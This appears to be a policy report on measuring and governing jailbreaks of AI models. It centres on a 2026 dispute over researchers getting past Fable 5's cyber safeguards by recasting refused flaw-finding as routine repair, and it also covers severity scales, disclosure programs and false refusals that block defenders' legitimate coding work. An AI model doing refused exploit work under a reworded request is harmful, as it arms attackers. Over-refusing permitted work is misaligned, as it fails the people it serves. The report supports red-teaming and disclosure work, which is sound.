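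GovAI also sketches composite "safeguard levels", which would combine several results to judge whether a model is adequately protected against a given kind of attacker. A regulator could use these more easily than a dozen percentages. But a composite can hide a weak component, as the resilience gap hides a bad baseline, so developers should publish the components too. GovAI says its framework is preliminary and that current tests mostly ignore account restrictions and monitoring after release. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard sets a level of resistance for a model to meet.

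### How much to publish

Publishing the full details of a jailbreak test would let other researchers repeat it, but would also give attackers a list of working prompts. MLCommons does not publish the attacks it used in version 0.5 of its benchmark or name the papers they came from, but it describes the attacks privately to the developers of the models it tested. In traditional cybersecurity, researchers usually give a company 30, 60 or 90 days to fix a flaw before discussing it in public, and Goel and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI.

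Secrecy also protects the test, because a developer that knew the exact prompts could train its model to refuse them. But outsiders can't tell how strong the attacks were. A model could get an excellent score because the testers used old tactics that developers had already blocked.

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that developers often disclose very little about the methods and results of their biological tests, except for those based on public benchmarks. Epoch AI accepts that fear of spreading dangerous information may be one reason, but doubts that it is the full explanation.

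That doubt seems justified, because many of the missing details would be of little use to an attacker. These include the number of requests, the attempts allowed per request, the grader's error rates and the false refusal rate. Exact prompts and harmful answers could help someone build a weapon or write a jailbreak, and there is little reason to make them public.

Results for each family of attacks fall in between. MLCommons is preparing to share results at this level, which would help developers and buyers see where a model is weak. If a named model has an unfixed flaw, attackers could also use the results to decide where to start, so it makes sense to delay them until the developer has had time to respond. Maple and colleagues suggest controlled access for the most sensitive material, so qualified auditors could check the test without the public seeing it. In its *Issue Brief*, the Frontier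 Model Forum, an industry group, proposes tiers of reporting for biological safety tests, and Goel and colleagues hope to adopt something similar for jailbreaks.

### What a reader needs to know

*Position* (2025), a paper on weaknesses in safety testing, finds problems at every stage, including repetitive requests, graders that nobody has checked by hand, and confusion between single-attempt and many-attempt results. To interpret a reported bypass rate, a reader needs to know:

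- the exact version of the model, the date, and which safeguards were on
- who the imagined attacker is, and what access and skill they have
- how many requests there were, on what subjects, and whether developers could have trained on them
- the kinds of attack, and whether the attackers could adapt them to this model
- how many attempts each request got, since a rate can rise steeply with repetition
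- what counted as a bypass, and how often the grader was wrong on responses like these
- the rate on plain requests, the rate under attack, and the uncertainty in both
- the rate for the most successful attack as well as the average
- how often the same setup refused legitimate requests on similar subjects
- whether the model showed signs of recognizing the test
- who ran the test, who paid for it, and what they left out of the published account

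## The Fable 5 dispute: judging one reported bypass

A bypass rate summarizes many attempts, but companies and governments sometimes have to decide what to do about a single report. In June 2026, the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models three days after their release, following a report that Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards on one of them. The two sides disagreed about how serious the finding was and had no agreed way to measure it.

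### From release to restriction

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Like the later 5.2 versions, they were the same underlying model with different safeguards. The model was very good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. Fable was open to the public, but only trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for cyber defenders, could use Mythos.

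Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from both models. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that the government had never used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

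Accounts of the preceding hours conflict. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, wrote on June 13 that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites a source close to the company who denies this. The source says the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes.

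The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Public access to Fable resumed on July 1.

### What the Amazon researchers did

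The most detailed outside account comes from Katie Moussouris, who created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon. Anthropic privately gave her the researchers' report and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. They asked three Claude models to look for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. When they presented the work as ordinary repair, the models did it. The researchers then turned the output into scripts for testing the repairs, which took several manual steps.

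Anthropic said in its June 30 account, but not in its first statement, that Fable had in one case written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. The code may be one of the test scripts that Moussouris describes, since one way to check a repair is to try the exploit again.

Moussouris says the method was "not a guardrail bypass", because defenders need to be able to ask for repairs. It was a jailbreak by the usual definition, because the model did work it had refused when asked differently. Her objection makes more sense as a claim that the first refusal was a false refusal. Anthropic takes a position in between. It had set Fable's filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, and it calls a method that only gets help with such requests a "minor" jailbreak.

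### The government's case

The best argument for the restriction is that only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's abilities. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports Sacks's view that a bypass giving access to a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. He added that Anthropic itself had wanted Mythos regulated as a cyberweapon. If researchers could bypass the safeguards within days, officials had reason to worry about what a foreign intelligence service would find, and the first proof of the worst case might have been an attack. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick gave a similar reason in his letter, naming military intelligence users in China and Russia as a risk.

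Earlier testing gave officials some support. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites Fable 5's model card, which disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. The jailbreak wasn't necessarily universal, but it showed that skilled attackers were making quick progress.

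Other parts of the government's case are harder to assess. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the model's full cyber abilities. Neither Moussouris nor Anthropic describes anything like that in Amazon's report, although the other five companies may have found more. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon but on an evaluation of the risks. In S&P Global's (2026) account of the hearing, he gives no findings from that evaluation and says other departments didn't review the order because the law didn't require it.

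### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. It tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, among others, could identify them too. All eight models it tried on the exploit demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it.

Anthropic also objected to the standard the order implied. It said that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, so recalling a model over one would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company had tried to make jailbreaks either narrow or very difficult to find, and it kept customers' data for 30 days to detect and stop successful attacks.

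Dozens of security professionals backed the company in an open letter. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes their view that models of Mythos's class are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "are not uniquely good". The signatories use these tools every day, so their letter is useful evidence about what other models can do. It is much weaker evidence about Amazon's finding, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report.

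Anthropic had made the comparison with other models in calls with the White House on June 12, before the order arrived. Fortune (2026) reports that officials were not persuaded and maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities.

### What one demonstration can show

A single bypass proves that a safeguard can fail. To judge how serious the failure is, a reviewer also needs to know how many harmful tasks the method works on, how much help it provides, whether an attacker could get that help elsewhere, and how easily other people could use the method.

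Anthropic's comparison with other models answers the third question only for the flaws in Amazon's report. If eight models can write the same exploit, the task is too easy to distinguish a model with Mythos's abilities from a much weaker one. A better test would use flaws that Mythos can find and other models mostly can't.

Suppose Mythos finds 60 of 100 such flaws and the best widely available model finds 15. The table shows two possible results for Fable when a tester uses the reported method.

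| | If Anthropic is right | If officials are right |
|---|---|---|
| Easy flaws found by Fable | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Easy flaws found by other models | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Hard flaws found by Fable | 16 of 100 | 55 of 100 |
| Hard flaws found by other models | 15 of 100 | 15 of 100 |

Results on the easy flaws are the same in both columns, so they can't settle the dispute. Anthropic says the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. It may have had other evidence for this, but *Redeploying Fable 5* describes only the comparison on the reported flaws. Amazon's examples don't show that the method would have worked on hard flaws.

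### A draft scale for severity

After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
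|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | The output greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | Works on one flaw or a narrow task | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes specialist knowledge to find | Already public |

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other qualities. Otherwise, its total score sets a minimum level. Reviewers can raise the level, for instance if the developer won't have a fix soon, but they can't lower it.

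If Anthropic's account of the Amazon method is right, the capability gain is zero or close to it, so the method would rank at or near the bottom of the scale even though it was easy to use and soon became public. If the officials' account is right, it would score highly for both capability gain and breadth. Both sides could have seen from the scale which test to run first, though it wouldn't have resolved their disagreement.

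Anthropic describes the scale as an early draft. It defines a universal jailbreak as a method that unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviors, but sets no numerical threshold. FAR.AI requires success on 75% of requests in a domain, and Anthropic's first bug bounty required answers to all ten questions. Under the new definition, two reviewers could disagree about whether a method that works on half of a list of cyber tasks is universal.

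CNAS proposed a different set of four criteria on June 26, while Fable was still offline. Three of them roughly match Anthropic's. The fourth, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works only for a single message or also through a long conversation or an agent's extended task. This is a useful addition because many cyberattacks require an agent to take a long series of steps. CNAS would also have two US agencies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on models from several companies. That would address an obvious weakness of Anthropic's scale, under which a developer could end up grading the flaws in its own product.

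In November, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, which security teams use to score ordinary software flaws. The Forum's system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, so the industry seems to be converging on similar criteria.

### When other models catch up

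Anthropic's scale measures capability gain against the tools available at the time. Its example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw before anyone else could, it would have been very dangerous. Finding it today would score zero, because every scanner detects it.

The comparison can change within months. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, could build complete exploits by itself. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but CAISI had also published an assessment of GLM-5.3's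 strong cyber abilities that month.

A jailbreak that gave an attacker Fable's exploit-building abilities would therefore probably get a lower score now than in June. That is reasonable if the score is meant to measure how much harm one more jailbreak adds. But it also means that a company's flaws get lower severity scores whenever a competitor releases a capable model with poor safeguards. If every developer relied on this argument, none would have much reason to fix jailbreaks that only let attackers do what they could already do with another model. Anyone reporting a severity score should therefore give the date and name the models used for comparison.

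### The new classifier and its cost

Before Fable returned, Anthropic trained an additional safety classifier on the behavior described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In a very small fraction of cases, Fable may still provide some information, which Anthropic says isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

Anthropic doesn't say how many cases it tested or how much they differed. Blocking all of 300 independent attempts would just about support a claim of a 99% block rate with 95% confidence. Blocking a much larger number of near-copies would be little evidence that the classifier blocks other attempts.

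The figure also doesn't cover variants that an attacker designs to avoid the new classifier. When Peng and colleagues retrained filters on a few examples, about 16 times as many attacks got through in altered form as in their original form, and an adaptive attacker could do better. To measure this for Fable, a red team would have to attack the new classifier with a fixed budget of attempts and report how many new versions of the technique worked. Anthropic says CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and considers them "extraordinarily strong", but Anthropic gives no bypass rate from those tests.

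The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't give the size of the increase, which matters because coding is a common use. If 10 in every million coding requests used the technique to do harm, and the classifier wrongly flagged an extra 0.5% of the rest, the classifier would stop nearly all of the 10 harmful requests and interrupt about 5,000 legitimate ones.

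A flagged request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, so a programmer gets a weaker model's answer instead of none. But Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the flaws described in Amazon's report and reproduce the exploit, so the new classifier may give little protection when flaws are that simple. It is most valuable if the technique would also have worked on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, which Anthropic considered unlikely.

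Moussouris had predicted in June that nobody could fix the behavior without making the model worse for defenders. Judging by the 99% figure, she seems to have been wrong about whether Anthropic could block the technique, but the extra false refusals support her point about the harm to defenders. In July, she criticized "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders", arguing that software flaws remain when a model can't help find them.

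### Grading requests that defenders also make

The dispute was difficult partly because the same request can come from an attacker or a defender. Anthropic has since published a list that divides cyber tasks into four categories.

| Category | Example | Fable 5's intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits | Block for now |
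| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, or fixing known flaws | Allow |

Most of what Amazon's researchers obtained belongs in the lower two rows. The exploit demonstration is harder to place because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk but described the episode as involving only routine defensive work. Other models could write the same exploit, which makes the bypass less serious, but that doesn't mean Fable was supposed to produce it.

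Scale AI, a company that tests models for developers and governments, handles such cases by scoring the request and the response separately. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) explains that graders first judge the request without seeing the response. Otherwise the same request would look innocent after a harmless response and malicious after a dangerous one. The graders then judge how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to do. For example, a user given working code only has to choose a target, whereas one given an explanation also has to write the code.

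The two scores together determine the severity. If a user asks for help checking their own code and the model produces a working scanner that goes too far, the finding is medium severity. The same scanner is a critical finding if the user named a target. If the request names a victim, even a general description of how to attack fails, but an answer to a defensive question fails only if it includes something like working attack code. Under these rules, most of the help in Amazon's report would probably pass, and the exploit demonstration might be a medium finding.

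The Amazon case shows a weakness in this approach. If an attacker pretends to be defending their own code, the graders will underestimate the harm of the request. Scale AI's graders disregard cover stories and score the whole conversation, so an attacker can't hide a harmful project by splitting it into innocent pieces. But if the whole conversation looks like ordinary maintenance, graders can't tell from the text who is asking. A developer would need other evidence, such as the user's identity or proof that they are authorized to test the system.

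In September 2026, Scale AI ran 1,849 human-written cyber-misuse prompts on six models. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model marked a response as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. An open-weight model had the highest violation rate, at 44%. The closed frontier models were all below 16%, and the best two were below 1%.

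These rates don't show how well the models served defenders, so Scale AI also counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure. To check for this, its testers write four versions of a prompt on one topic and see whether the model becomes more cautious as the risk increases. The prompts were also single messages, although Oathout and colleagues recommend testing models as coding agents because attackers use them that way.

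### Reporting a jailbreak to the developer

Amazon's finding reached the White House through its chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to press reports that Nolan summarizes. Most people who find a jailbreak have no such contacts and may not even have a way to tell the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from whatever programs they had for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (then called xAI) evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

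OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programs for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and require researchers to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Some secrecy is sensible until the developer has fixed a jailbreak, but Anthropic's agreement also covers jailbreaks it has already fixed. Researchers may not be free to warn another company whose model has the same weakness. The developer also decides how serious each finding is, using criteria the researcher can't see.

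The Fable dispute led to a more open way to report cyber jailbreaks. Anthropic now accepts reports about Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish the finding after agreeing on timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. The program doesn't pay for reports, which may put off the most skilled researchers, and it doesn't cover jailbreaks related to weapons.

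Barton-Cooper and Gleave want other developers to open similar channels year-round, for every dangerous domain. Under their proposal, only full prompts and harmful outputs would stay secret, and researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Developers would publish their grading criteria, and an independent expert would hear appeals. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has both an interest in how companies treat outside findings and direct experience of the problem.

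Google argues that such programs are not the right solution because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of attacks after seeing a few examples. The evidence on altered attacks suggests that both are partly right. A quick patch can stop the reported method and many similar ones, but it may leave the underlying weakness in place, so researchers would need to be able to report that a fix had failed.

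For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse. It would grade reports by a common standard, notify every affected developer and the relevant government agencies at the same time, and set a deadline before publication. It would also publish how long each company took to fix its flaws. They model it on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into that center's existing process, though developers can still choose not to respond.
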